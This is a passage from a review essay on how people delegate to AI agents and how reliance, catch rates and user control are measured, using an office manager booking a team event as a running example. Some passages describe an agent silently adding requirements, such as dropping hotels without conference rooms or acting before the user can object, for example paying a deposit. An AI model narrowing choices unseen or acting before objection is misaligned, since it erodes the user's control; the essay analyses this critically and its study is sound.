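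The illustration shows how much this kind of self-knowledge can be worth. Suppose two-thirds of the user's decisions are easy and she gets 95% of them right, while the rest are hard and she gets half of them right. Her average is still 80%. If the agent does equally well on both kinds and she can tell them apart, she should keep the easy decisions, worth $90 each after subtracting the cost of her time, and delegate the hard ones for $78 each. She then averages $86, more than she gets from carefully reviewing every choice the agent makes. If she can't tell them apart, the best she can do without reviewing is to delegate everything for $78 each.

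Overconfidence doesn't explain every refusal, though. In the chip game, the players who wanted no AI were the least confident group beforehand, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 or more for the other groups.

At work, people have another reason to keep a decision. Zhu and colleagues point out that an employee who hands over an important negotiation may have to answer for a mistake that nobody checked, and that it is unclear how she and the system's developers would share the blame. The chip game had no such risk. If the office manager's boss would forgive her for choosing a mediocre hotel but not for letting software choose one, she has a good reason to choose it herself, even if the software's choice has a higher expected value.

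She may not be free to choose, either. *A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026) considers workers whose employers encourage more delegation than they want, or allow less. According to the model, workers in both situations adapt in ways that preserve their sense of personal control. A ban on agents might therefore disturb a manager used to handing off her bookings as much as an order to use agents would disturb a colleague who likes to make her own.

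### What people want to hand over

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one task from each area, each respondent rated how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, and in 32% of those answers respondents wanted no AI at all. Work tasks averaged 1.96. The manager's event involves both travel and work, so it is hard to say where it would fall.

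The averages don't show how much people disagreed. Personal finance had a middling score of 2.07, but about 17% of answers gave the AI the entire task and 19% gave it nothing, both larger shares than in the survey as a whole.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and slightly less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Someone who enjoys planning a trip, for example, loses that enjoyment by delegating it, even if the agent plans it perfectly. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the analysis controlled for the other factors. These are correlations, so trust may lead people to delegate, or people who like delegating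 may come to trust agents.

Respondents would typically pay $10 for a one-off automated service, but only $5 for travel, the area they were keenest to automate. They may be glad to hand off a task without thinking the help is worth much. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and 88% of respondents considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so the general public may be more reluctant.

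Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which AI people would choose to help them. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas, each with answers from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. A participant might rank caring for friends above achievement. One advisor tells her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares, which matches both her likely decision and her reasons. Another tells her to go because it will strengthen her reputation, which matches only the decision. The third tells her to stay at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself, which matches only her reasons.

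When participants picked an advisor to ask about a similar decision, they chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear the case for the alternative in terms they accept. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Many people who care about their friends would still stay at home to prepare, so some participants may have picked the advisor classed as sharing only their reasons because they agreed with its recommendation.

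Participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and could choose one of the advisors or refuse them all. They refused 12% of the time when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because Park and colleagues used the same six tasks for both but different situations for drafting. Participants with the strongest value priorities refused drafts 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest.

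In these new tasks, the advisor that agreed with participants only on their reasons lost its lead, and no advisor reliably replaced it. The extra autonomy might explain this. When the manager makes the decision herself, she can use such an advisor's arguments and ignore its recommendation, but when it acts for her, its recommendation becomes the decision. However, participants picked advisors for the new tasks without seeing what they would do there, so something other than the extra autonomy may have changed their choices. Participants were still willing to let one of the advisors act 62% of the time, which seems high for tasks like screening job candidates. The figure might be lower if a real candidate's job depended on the decision.

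### Veto windows and partial delegation

With a *veto window*, the agent announces what it is going to do and does it after a set time unless the user stops it. This falls between approving each action and delegating it, and is the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Zhu and colleagues propose a queue that shows each trade with the reasons for it, then releases it automatically. They hope this would keep the benefits of the delegate and give users back a sense of control, but they haven't tested it. They also warn that users who feel they must check every trade will lose the time they hoped to save.

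Approval and a veto window differ in what happens when the user does nothing. If the hotel will release the rooms at noon and the manager is in a meeting until one, an agent that needs her approval loses the rooms, and an agent with a veto window books them. The veto window is better if she can cancel for free afterwards, but if the deposit is non-refundable, she may prefer to lose the rooms.

The economic case for a veto window is that the user can review only the decisions that matter most. Suppose that, in the illustration, a quarter of the agent's decisions cause three-quarters of its losses, and that the user can recognise these decisions, perhaps because they involve large payments. If she reviews only those and removes half of their losses, she saves an average of $8.25 per decision and spends $1 on reviewing. She ends up with $85.25, slightly more than if she reviewed everything,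 for a quarter of the work. If she picks the quarter at random, she saves only $2.75 and ends up with $79.75. A veto window therefore depends on her knowing where the agent is likely to go wrong, much as good delegation depends on her knowing where she is likely to go wrong herself.

For decisions about amounts, she could also give the agent's recommendation partial weight. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a rule that averages an AI's recommendation with one from an independently checked source. If last year's accounts suggest a budget of $18,000, the AI recommends $24,000 and the AI's weight is a quarter, the budget is $19,500. The weight rises or falls with evidence of how reliable the AI has been, which doesn't include the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, this rule did best by Dixon's measure except when the AI was persistently poor, when a simpler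 rule that stayed close to the checked source did better. Dixon tested the rule on simulated and historical market data, but not on people. The rule also can't help her choose a hotel, because two hotels can't be averaged.

A veto window doesn't give the manager effective control if the notice arrives while she is in a meeting and the window closes before she can read it. The 2018 finding on algorithm aversion suggests that people are more willing to use a system if they can intervene even slightly, so the veto might still make her comfortable with delegating, even if she never uses it. Anyone who tests a veto window should therefore measure the catch rate as well as ask users whether they feel in control.

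## Measuring compliance and reliance

Studies of people and AI systems use the word "compliance" for at least three kinds of behaviour. Some use it for uptake, as Zhu and colleagues did in the chip game. Uptake is the number of people who use a tool divided by the number who could. If a company offers an agent to fifty employees and thirty-six try it, uptake is 72%, even if some of them gave up after a morning. Other studies use it for adoption, which means acting on the tool's recommendations. An employee who consults the agent about every hotel but never books one it recommends counts towards uptake but not adoption.

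Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies how people respond to warnings, uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for not acting when there is no alarm. Suppose the agent checks 100 invoices from the team event and flags ten as suspicious. The manager looks into nine of the ten, so her compliance is 90%. She also spot-checks four of the other ninety and leaves eighty-six alone, so her reliance is about 96%. She went along with the agent on 95 of the 100 invoices, but the two rates are worth separating because different errors can lower them. False alarms give her a reason to ignore the next flag, while missed overcharges give her a reason to check invoices that the agent has passed.

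Reliance in Meyer's sense is hard to measure because leaving an invoice alone produces no event to record. Software can log whether she opened it, but not whether she read it. Yet much of what an agent does falls under reliance, because an agent that books, pays and confirms without trouble raises no alarm.

### How often people follow advice

The approval rate is easy to collect because usage logs, such as those of coding agents, record how many proposals a person received and how many she accepted. But the rate depends on the agent as much as on the person. A manager who accepts 95 out of 100 proposals may be inattentive, or she may have a very good agent.

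Most experiments collect more than this by having people decide twice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. (These studies use "reliance" broadly, for following advice at all, which in the terms used here is adoption.)

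Suppose the manager checks 100 expense claims in this way. For each claim, she decides whether it is within the rules, sees the agent's opinion and decides again:

| Her first answer | Agent's advice | Claims | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right in all 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Wrong in all 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Changes to the right answer in 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 6 |

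Her final answer matches the agent's advice on 89 claims, so her *agreement fraction* is 89%. She had already reached the same answer by herself on 65 of those claims, so this figure overstates the agent's influence on her answers.

The switch rate leaves those claims out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions a person switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which they first disagreed. The manager and the agent disagreed on 35 claims and she switched on 24, a rate of 69%. This measures the agent's influence better, but it doesn't show whether that influence was good. The rate would still be 69% if her 24 switches included all ten claims where she was right and the agent was wrong.

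When the decision is an amount, people can move part of the way. *Weight of advice* measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the manager first thinks of spending $18,000, the agent recommends $24,000 and she settles on $20,000, the weight is 2,000 / 6,000, or one third. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their list of formulas, which would give her a weight of 3. In bargaining, a party that makes a concession also moves towards another party's position, but both sides may move.

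The weight is undefined if the advice equals her first figure, and erratic if the two are close. If the agent recommends $18,100 and she ends up at $18,500 for reasons of her own, the weight is 5. Averages can mislead too, because a group's average is 0.5 whether everybody meets the advice halfway or half ignore it and half copy it. The weight also doesn't depend on how good the advice was. If the ideal budget was $19,000, the manager went from $1,000 too low to $1,000 too high after listening to the agent.

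### Whether they were right to follow it

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed scoring good and bad advice separately, using only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out the two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person changed to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong and the AI was right. For the manager, this is 20 out of 25, or 80%.
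- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she kept her right answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong. For her, this is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the AI's advice matches the person's initial answer, because if she then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. They also see an ethical difference between a person who abandoned the right answer because of the AI's advice and a person who would have been wrong anyway.

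The two ratios are most useful together. Someone who switches at random 69% of the time will on average score 69% on relative AI reliance and 31% on relative self-reliance. At any switching rate, random switching gives two scores that add up to 100% on average. The manager's add up to 140%, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. If a new feature raises one ratio and lowers the other by the same amount, it has made people more or less compliant without making them more discerning.

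Some explanations of AI advice seem to increase relative AI reliance but reduce relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations that included examples had relative AI reliance an estimated 0.3% to 32.9% higher than those whose explanations only pointed to features of the case. But their relative self-reliance was an estimated 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of participants who got no explanation. The intervals are too wide to show whether the gain outweighed the loss, and a single combined score might have shown no effect.

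A combined score can also improve just because people follow more advice, if most of that advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

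Low self-reliance isn't always a fault. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, a person does best by always following either the AI or her own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have a pattern she can learn, for example if an agent never accounts for step-free access.

Many studies report *over-reliance* instead, and the rate depends heavily on the denominator. The agent talked the manager out of four right answers. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides such cases by all 35 initial disagreements, which gives 11%. Dividing by the ten cases in which she was initially right and the agent wrong gives 40%, and dividing by all 70 cases in which she was initially right gives 6%. Under what they call the traditional view, over-reliance means ending up with the AI's wrong answer, whether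 or not the AI changed the person's mind. This adds the five shared mistakes, so the rate is nine of the fifteen cases in which the agent was wrong, or 60%. All four figures describe the same manager on the same day, so rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

All of these measures except the agreement fraction and the traditional version of over-reliance need a first answer from the person, and in everyday use there often isn't one. The manager asks the agent for a hotel because she doesn't have one in mind. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of giving doctors AI support, calls this arrangement "AI-first" and the one in most experiments, where the person answers first, "human-first". It classes human-first as a way of inhibiting the use of AI, because it adds friction meant to prevent mindless reliance. An experimenter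 who asks for a first answer to measure deference may therefore also reduce it.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

An agent proposes 1,000 bookings, and Anna and Ben each review all of them. Thirty are bad, and each reviewer rejects thirty. Anna reads carefully and rejects exactly the bad ones. Ben has noticed that his boss gets suspicious of people who approve everything, so he rejects thirty at random.

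| | Anna | Ben (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad proposals rejected | 30 | 0.9 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| Good proposals rejected | 0 | 29.1 |

Ben can expect to catch about one bad booking, and there is a 40% chance that he catches none. Nobody could tell him apart from Anna using the approval log. A longer log wouldn't help, because his approval rate would stay at 97% however many bookings he reviewed.

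Accuracy does separate the two reviewers, and 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported it. Anna is right every time and Ben about 94% of the time. But a third reviewer who approved all 1,000 bookings without looking would be right 97% of the time, and would look better than Ben and nearly as good as Anna. When bad proposals are rare, a reviewer's accuracy mostly measures how often the agent's proposals are good.

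To tell the reviewers apart, a company has to know which bookings were bad. It could audit a random sample afterwards, checking each booking more carefully than the reviewers could. It could also mix in some proposals that it knows are bad, and block payment for any that a reviewer approves. It shouldn't rely on complaints alone, because it would miss any bad booking that nobody complained about.

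Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors requires planting many of them. If she catches ten out of twenty, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Narrowing that to about ten points either way takes around a hundred planted errors. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A hotel in the wrong country is easy to spot, so a test of such errors will overstate how well reviewers do. And if planting makes errors much more common than usual, reviewers may look harder than they normally would.

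A reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad proposal, so alongside the catch rate we also need to measure the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. Ben rejects 3% of the bad proposals and 3% of the good ones, as we would expect if he weren't responding to their content at all. Anna rejects all of the bad proposals and none of the good ones.

All of this assumes that a proposal is good or bad regardless of who judges it. If a manager has asked for step-free access, an experimenter can plant a hotel without it, but can't easily plant one that she would dislike for reasons she has never put into words. For matters of taste, about the best an experimenter can do is show her the rejected alternatives later, give her plenty of time, and count how often she wishes she had chosen differently. She may still defend a choice just because she made it.

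### How much of the outcome comes from the person

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed measuring a person's contribution by how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once one knows what the automation did. If almost none remains, the person contributed very little. The measure can be used without knowing the right answer.

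They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. An outcome with two equally likely results has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In general, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible results, where p is the probability of each. If Z is the action finally taken and Y is the automation's output, the person's responsibility is

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

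where H(Z) is the entropy of the action and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that is left, on average, once Y is known. The score is 0 if the automation's output completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They find that the operator's responsibility is often low even when she has major functions, because a sensible operator gives a reliable system's classification so much weight that her decisions can be predicted from it. They conclude that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" are misleading. In their model, it makes no difference whether the system waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. This holds only when the operator decides in time, so it does not apply to the manager who is in a meeting when the veto window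 closes.

The measure can mislead when people behave less sensibly, because random overrides raise the score. Suppose an agent recommends paying half of a company's invoices and holding the other half, and a clerk makes the final decision. If the clerk overrides the agent at random on 3% of invoices of each kind, H(Z) is 1 bit and about 0.19 bits of uncertainty remain once the recommendation is known, so the score is about 0.19. If he overrides it at random on 30%, the score is about 0.88. If he ignores the agent and tosses a coin for every invoice, the score is 1, the maximum.

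A colleague who overrides the same 3% of each kind, but only where the agent is wrong, also scores 0.19. She could raise her score only by overruling the agent when it was right. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their weapons example by assuming an operator who is rational, knows how reliable the system is and has information of her own. Under those assumptions, unpredictability is a sign of independent judgement, but in data from real reviewers it may just reflect overrides like Ben's, which don't involve such judgement.

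If Z is whether a booking is approved and Y is the agent's recommendation, the measure can't distinguish Anna from Ben either. The agent recommends approval all 1,000 times, so knowing its recommendation removes none of the uncertainty about whether a booking is approved, and they both score 1.

A low score doesn't establish that someone lacks effective control. A clerk who reads every recommendation and would overrule a bad one scores 0 if no bad one appears, the same as a clerk who reads none of them. The model also assumes that the person and the system behave the same way throughout, so a single score can't describe someone who checks a little less each month.

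### Delegation and adoption in the same people

Experiments usually study either delegation or adoption. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both in the same people at two quiz tournaments totalling 24 games. The 23 players were experienced competitors who formed nine teams. Their AI teammates were 16 agents that entrants to an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents answered 30% to 80% of questions correctly. Each team picked two agents and at first knew only their nicknames.

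Teams delegated to agents in the "tossup" questions. A moderator read out clues that got easier as they went on, and any player or agent could buzz in and answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one shut the whole team out of the question and could lose it five points. An agent answered without anyone's approval unless its team had muted it. One agent buzzed in during a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

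Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily. Together, the teams got 79% of the gain that perfect hindsight would have allowed. These figures are estimates, because nobody knows whether a human teammate would have got the question right if the agent hadn't buzzed first.

Teams were much less impressive at timing. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early, by an average of 9.8 questions. But Gor and colleagues also report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, which is impossible if only 18% of decisions were early by that much, so the timing figures may be unreliable. The paper's abstract reports 387 delegation decisions, but these are responses to tossup questions, and teams decided to mute an agent only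 about 150 times.

Adoption came in the "bonus" questions. The human players first agreed on an answer of their own, then saw an answer from each of their two agents with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the results were:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
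| Better of the two agents, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

So the teams did better with the agents than they could have done by leaving every question to them. When a team was wrong and at least one agent had the right answer, the team failed to take it 3.9% of the time. When a team was right to begin with, the agents misled it 1.7% of the time. (The version that Gor and colleagues published in July 2026 puts these at 3.7% and 1.5%.)

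Like the manager's 6%, the 1.7% is low partly because its denominator is broad. In 604 of the 666 cases where a team's first answer was right, at least one agent agreed with it, so the team had little reason to change its mind. In the other 62, neither agent agreed, and the team gave up its right answer 12.9% of the time. That is only about eight cases, and the counts for right and wrong first answers add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, 12.9% is several times the overall rate of 1.7%.

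The missed opportunities were also concentrated. Teams that were unsure of their answer failed to take a right one 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% for confident teams. About half of the misses came from 31 cases in which one agent backed the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may have been sensible. By their counts, one agent backed the team's right answer while the other disagreed in at least 183 cases, so keeping an answer that one agent supported was right about six times as often as switching would have been.

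Neither error rate covers cases where a team had no good answer of its own and accepted a bad one from an agent. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was correct in only 73.4% of these cases. In a quiz, a team with no idea loses nothing by adopting the agent's answer. The manager who asks for "somewhere nice" has no specific answer either, but a bad choice of hotel can cost her company money.

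Gor and colleagues argue that the teams weren't deferring blindly, since they got better at choosing between agents that disagreed. The teams picked the right agent 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later, though some of this improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out before the playoffs. The agents' confidence scores were little help, since choices based on them were right only about half the time. Teams also tended to favour explanations that contained quotations. Quotations were a weak sign that the answer was correct, and an explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better one.

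The tournaments show why delegation and adoption need separate measures. A muted agent could no longer buzz in, but its team still saw its suggestions on bonus questions, so players could stop trusting it to act and still use its advice. Nine teams are too few to establish whether people who delegate well also adopt well. The players were also experts in a game with clear answers and quick feedback, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. People who use an agent at work are often between novices and experts in skill, and many never learn which of its proposals were bad.

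### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people use the tool at all? | Uptake | Usage records | Whether they follow it |
| How often do they accept its proposals? | Approval rate | A log of approvals | Whether the proposals were good |
| Do they act on its alarms? | Compliance in Meyer's sense | A record of alarms and responses | Problems that raised no alarm |
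| Do they rest on its silence? | Reliance in Meyer's sense | A record of what they checked unprompted | Whether they checked properly |
| How often does advice change their minds? | Switch rate | A first answer | Whether the change was an improvement |
| How far does advice move an estimate? | Weight of advice | A first figure | Whether the advice was good |
| Can they tell good advice from bad? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | A first answer and the right answer | Cases where person and AI first agreed |
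| Would they stop a bad proposal? | Catch rate, with the share of good proposals rejected | Planted or independently known errors | Errors unlike the ones tested |
| How predictable is the outcome from the system's output? | Douer and Meyer's responsibility score | Outputs that vary, and many decisions | Whether overrides were sensible |
| Do they delegate at the right times? | Result compared with the best policy in hindsight | An estimate of what would have happened otherwise | What they could have known at the time |

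## How users and agents settle what is wanted

When the office manager asks for "somewhere nice", she and the agent still have to work out what she wants, and they will end up with some requirements she never stated.

### Preferences that form during the exchange

The manager knows some of what she wants before she starts, such as beds for twenty-four people and a bill under $30,000. She forms other preferences only when she has to weigh one thing against another. For example, she has no reason to consider whether she would make people share rooms to stay on a lake until the agent finds a lakeside hotel with only fifteen rooms.

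This complicates the test for effective control, which is whether the outcome would have followed the user's judgement had she judged differently. If the agent's proposals help to form her judgement, the outcome can follow it perfectly and still depend heavily on the agent. It helps to ask whether she would keep her preference after seeing other proposals. Suppose she decides she wants a hotel by a lake because the agent shows her a photo of one. If she would still choose the lake after seeing hotels in the mountains and by the sea, the agent has helped her find out what she likes. If she would have wanted whatever the first photo showed, the agent decided the outcome by choosing that photo.

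### Five moves in planning the event

The table shows one possible exchange between the manager and the agent. She has asked for somewhere nice in May or June, within the budget.

| Move | What happens | Requirement it adds | Did she state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Agent asks whether she would like a lake or the city, and she picks the lake | By a lake | Yes, from the two choices on offer |
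| Draft | Agent sends a plan for 9 to 11 June, with single rooms and a workshop, for $25,200 | Single rooms, a workshop | No |
| List of options | She asks for alternatives and gets three hotels, all with conference rooms | A conference room | No |
| Objection | She turns down all three because they feel like business hotels | Not like a business hotel | Yes |
| Revised requirement | Agent searches again for hotels with fewer than forty bedrooms | Fewer than forty bedrooms | No |

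The agent chose the topic of its question and left the answer to her. It did not ask about food or step-free access, so those will matter only if she brings them up.

The draft adds the most, but she can see what it adds and cross out anything she doesn't want, such as a workshop. The price is easier to miss. Nobody had decided how much of the $30,000 to spend, and now $25,200 looks like the normal amount. If she doesn't comment on it, the agent will probably treat it as agreed.

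The agent assumed that a work event needs a conference room and dropped every hotel without one. The user can't see this requirement, because she sees only the hotels that are left. She might have been happy to hold the meetings in a garden.

She disliked the atmosphere of the three hotels, and the agent turned this objection into the last requirement, a limit on size, which a search engine can handle. The new search excludes a grand old hotel with eighty bedrooms that she would have loved. She can correct this only if the agent tells her about the limit.

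A user planning an event would spend a whole afternoon on it if she had to state every requirement herself, so the agent can usefully add some. Her control depends on whether she gets a chance to reject the ones she disagrees with. She may also make a concession, such as giving up May when she hears that the lakeside hotels are full. A hotel bargaining with her would gain from that concession, but an agent working for her shouldn't.

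### Who adds the requirements

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) developed CoTrace, a tool that counts who contributes what in such exchanges. They define a goal as a desired outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and its requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. Each requirement must be specific enough for a reader to judge whether the result meets it.

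Language models split each message into single actions and label each one by whether it shapes the goal, carries it out or does neither. They also list the requirements, note which action introduced each one, and score how much other actions influenced it. Indirect influence, such as a question that prompted the requirement, scores 1 to 3, and direct influence scores 4 or 5. CoTrace adds up the scores for each party. If the agent's question about the lake scores 2 and the manager's answer scores 5, she gets five-sevenths of the credit for that requirement, or 71%.

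Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Users did 75% to 89% of the goal shaping, depending on the task, while the models did 96% to 99% of the execution. The models rarely set the overall outcome, but their share was larger for subtasks and larger still for individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually added more requirements than the users did. In technical work, the models often added constraints and correctness checks that users rarely mention. In writing and planning, they mostly added the same kinds of requirements as users.

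The users' share of 75% to 89% probably understates the models' influence. CoTrace normally labels writing a draft as execution, so if a draft gives the user a new idea, the model's part in that idea doesn't count as goal shaping. Drafts seem to prompt new ideas often. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users introduced under the assistant's indirect influence, and 18 of them followed a draft, a plan or other material from the assistant. Of 30 requirements that assistants introduced, 14 filled in a vague goal or an implied preference. The samples are small, but they fit the idea that people work out what they want partly by reacting to what the assistant produces.

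In simulations by Kim and colleagues, with language models playing both the user and the assistant, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could give only vague directions. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because the rises they report separately for two versions of the simulation, 32 and 18 points, are both smaller than the overall rise of 39. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

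### Why agents seem to add less

One might expect agents to shape goals more than chatbots do, because they do more of the work alone. Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the chatbot logs with logs of people working with agents:

| Task | Requirements added by chatbots | Requirements added by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Data analysis | 47.0% | 5.6% |
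| Planning | 37.7% | 18.4% |

They conclude that agents act with more autonomy but take less initiative in shaping goals. This may be right, but CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states or openly adopts. If an agent silently drops every hotel without a conference room, it narrows the manager's choice, but CoTrace doesn't count that requirement. The two sets of logs also come from different people doing different work.

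In another simulation, Kim and colleagues made agents send a message before each use of a tool, and the agents' share of requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. They think the messages gave the agents a chance to propose next steps. But the share would also have risen if the agents had been making similar choices all along and now had to announce them, and the simulation can't distinguish between these explanations.

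Either way, a message lets the user object, provided that it arrives in time. Of the requirements the assistants added in the simulations, they fully carried out 35% in the same turn they introduced them. This is harmless if the agent has only drafted an itinerary, since the manager can ask for another. If it has paid a deposit, she finds out only after the money is spent.

### How far to trust the count

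CoTrace's results depend on the model that judges the logs, mainly GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked samples of the model's output and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. This shows that most of what the model found was valid, but the check didn't measure how much it missed.

The count can change greatly depending on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2 traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant had written. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model and probably a worse judge, traced 77% to the assistant and found 2.7 times as many requirements in total. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked conversations by the user's share of goal shaping in much the same order as GPT-5.2 (correlation 0.84), but it was working from GPT-5.2's list of requirements.

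Kim and colleagues also corrupted up to 30% of the judge's labels at random, and their main findings held in at least 86% of trials. But random errors partly cancel out, so this test doesn't show whether the findings would withstand a consistent bias. Six of the nine influence errors in the manual check concerned who deserved the credit. In some of these, the user had set a broad goal and the model had worked out the specific requirements, but the judge credited the user. If that mistake is common, the models' true share is higher than reported.

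In a further study, ten people planned a trip with a language model, rated how much they and the model had each contributed, then looked at CoTrace's analysis and rated the contributions again. On a five-point scale, their ratings of their own part in the execution fell by an average of 1.8 points. Their ratings of the model's part in shaping the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, so the mean dropped by only 0.4. Nine of the ten said the tool had helped them notice something new about the collaboration.

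Kim and colleagues take these shifts as a sign that people had misjudged their own contributions. That assumes CoTrace's scores were right, but participants may simply have moved their ratings towards the scores they were shown. One participant objected that the tool gave her no credit for choosing among the model's suggestions, which she had used as a starting point. The manager who compares three hotels and picks one could make the same objection.

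### Who decides in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

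This resembles what Kim and colleagues found in chatbot logs, where people set the direction and the system filled in the details. But the two studies measure influence differently. If Claude suggests an approach and the user adopts it, CoTrace can divide the credit between them, whereas Anthropic's classifier must assign the decision to one or the other. A share of decisions also counts trivial and important choices equally.

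Users who leave execution to the agent may still be in control. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each prompt led to about twelve actions, compared with five for apparent novices. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in a success confirmed by the transcript, such as code that passed its tests. Perhaps people who know exactly what they want can safely hand over more of the work. However, the model rated expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, and precise instructions counted as a sign of expertise, so part of the link may come from the method.

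Anthropic was studying its own product, and it left out sessions that run without a user present. Users presumably make fewer decisions in those sessions, at least once the work has started.

Planning and execution are also harder to separate outside software. Most users don't care which file contains a function as long as the program works. Whether people share rooms at the team event could count as a detail of execution, but the twenty-four people attending will notice it.

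### When the agent leads

When a user and an agent disagree, the agent needs a rule for when to insist on its own plan and when to give in. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, worked out such a rule for robots. In their main example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door, because its sensor points forwards, but the person doesn't know this and may start the other way round. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

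In the model, a person who notices that the robot is following a different plan switches to it with a certain probability, which the researchers call the person's *adaptability*. The robot doesn't know how adaptable a new partner is, so it starts with a guess and revises it after each disagreement. Suppose that there are two equally common types of people. Firm people switch with probability 0.2 and flexible people with probability 0.8. If the person switches once, Bayes' rule gives

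P(flexible | switched) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The robot now estimates a 0.68 chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that this person will switch at the next disagreement, up from 0.5. If the person had refused instead, the probability that they were flexible would have dropped to 0.2, and after a second refusal to about 0.06. At some point, continuing to insist would do more harm than the better plan would do good, and the robot gives in.

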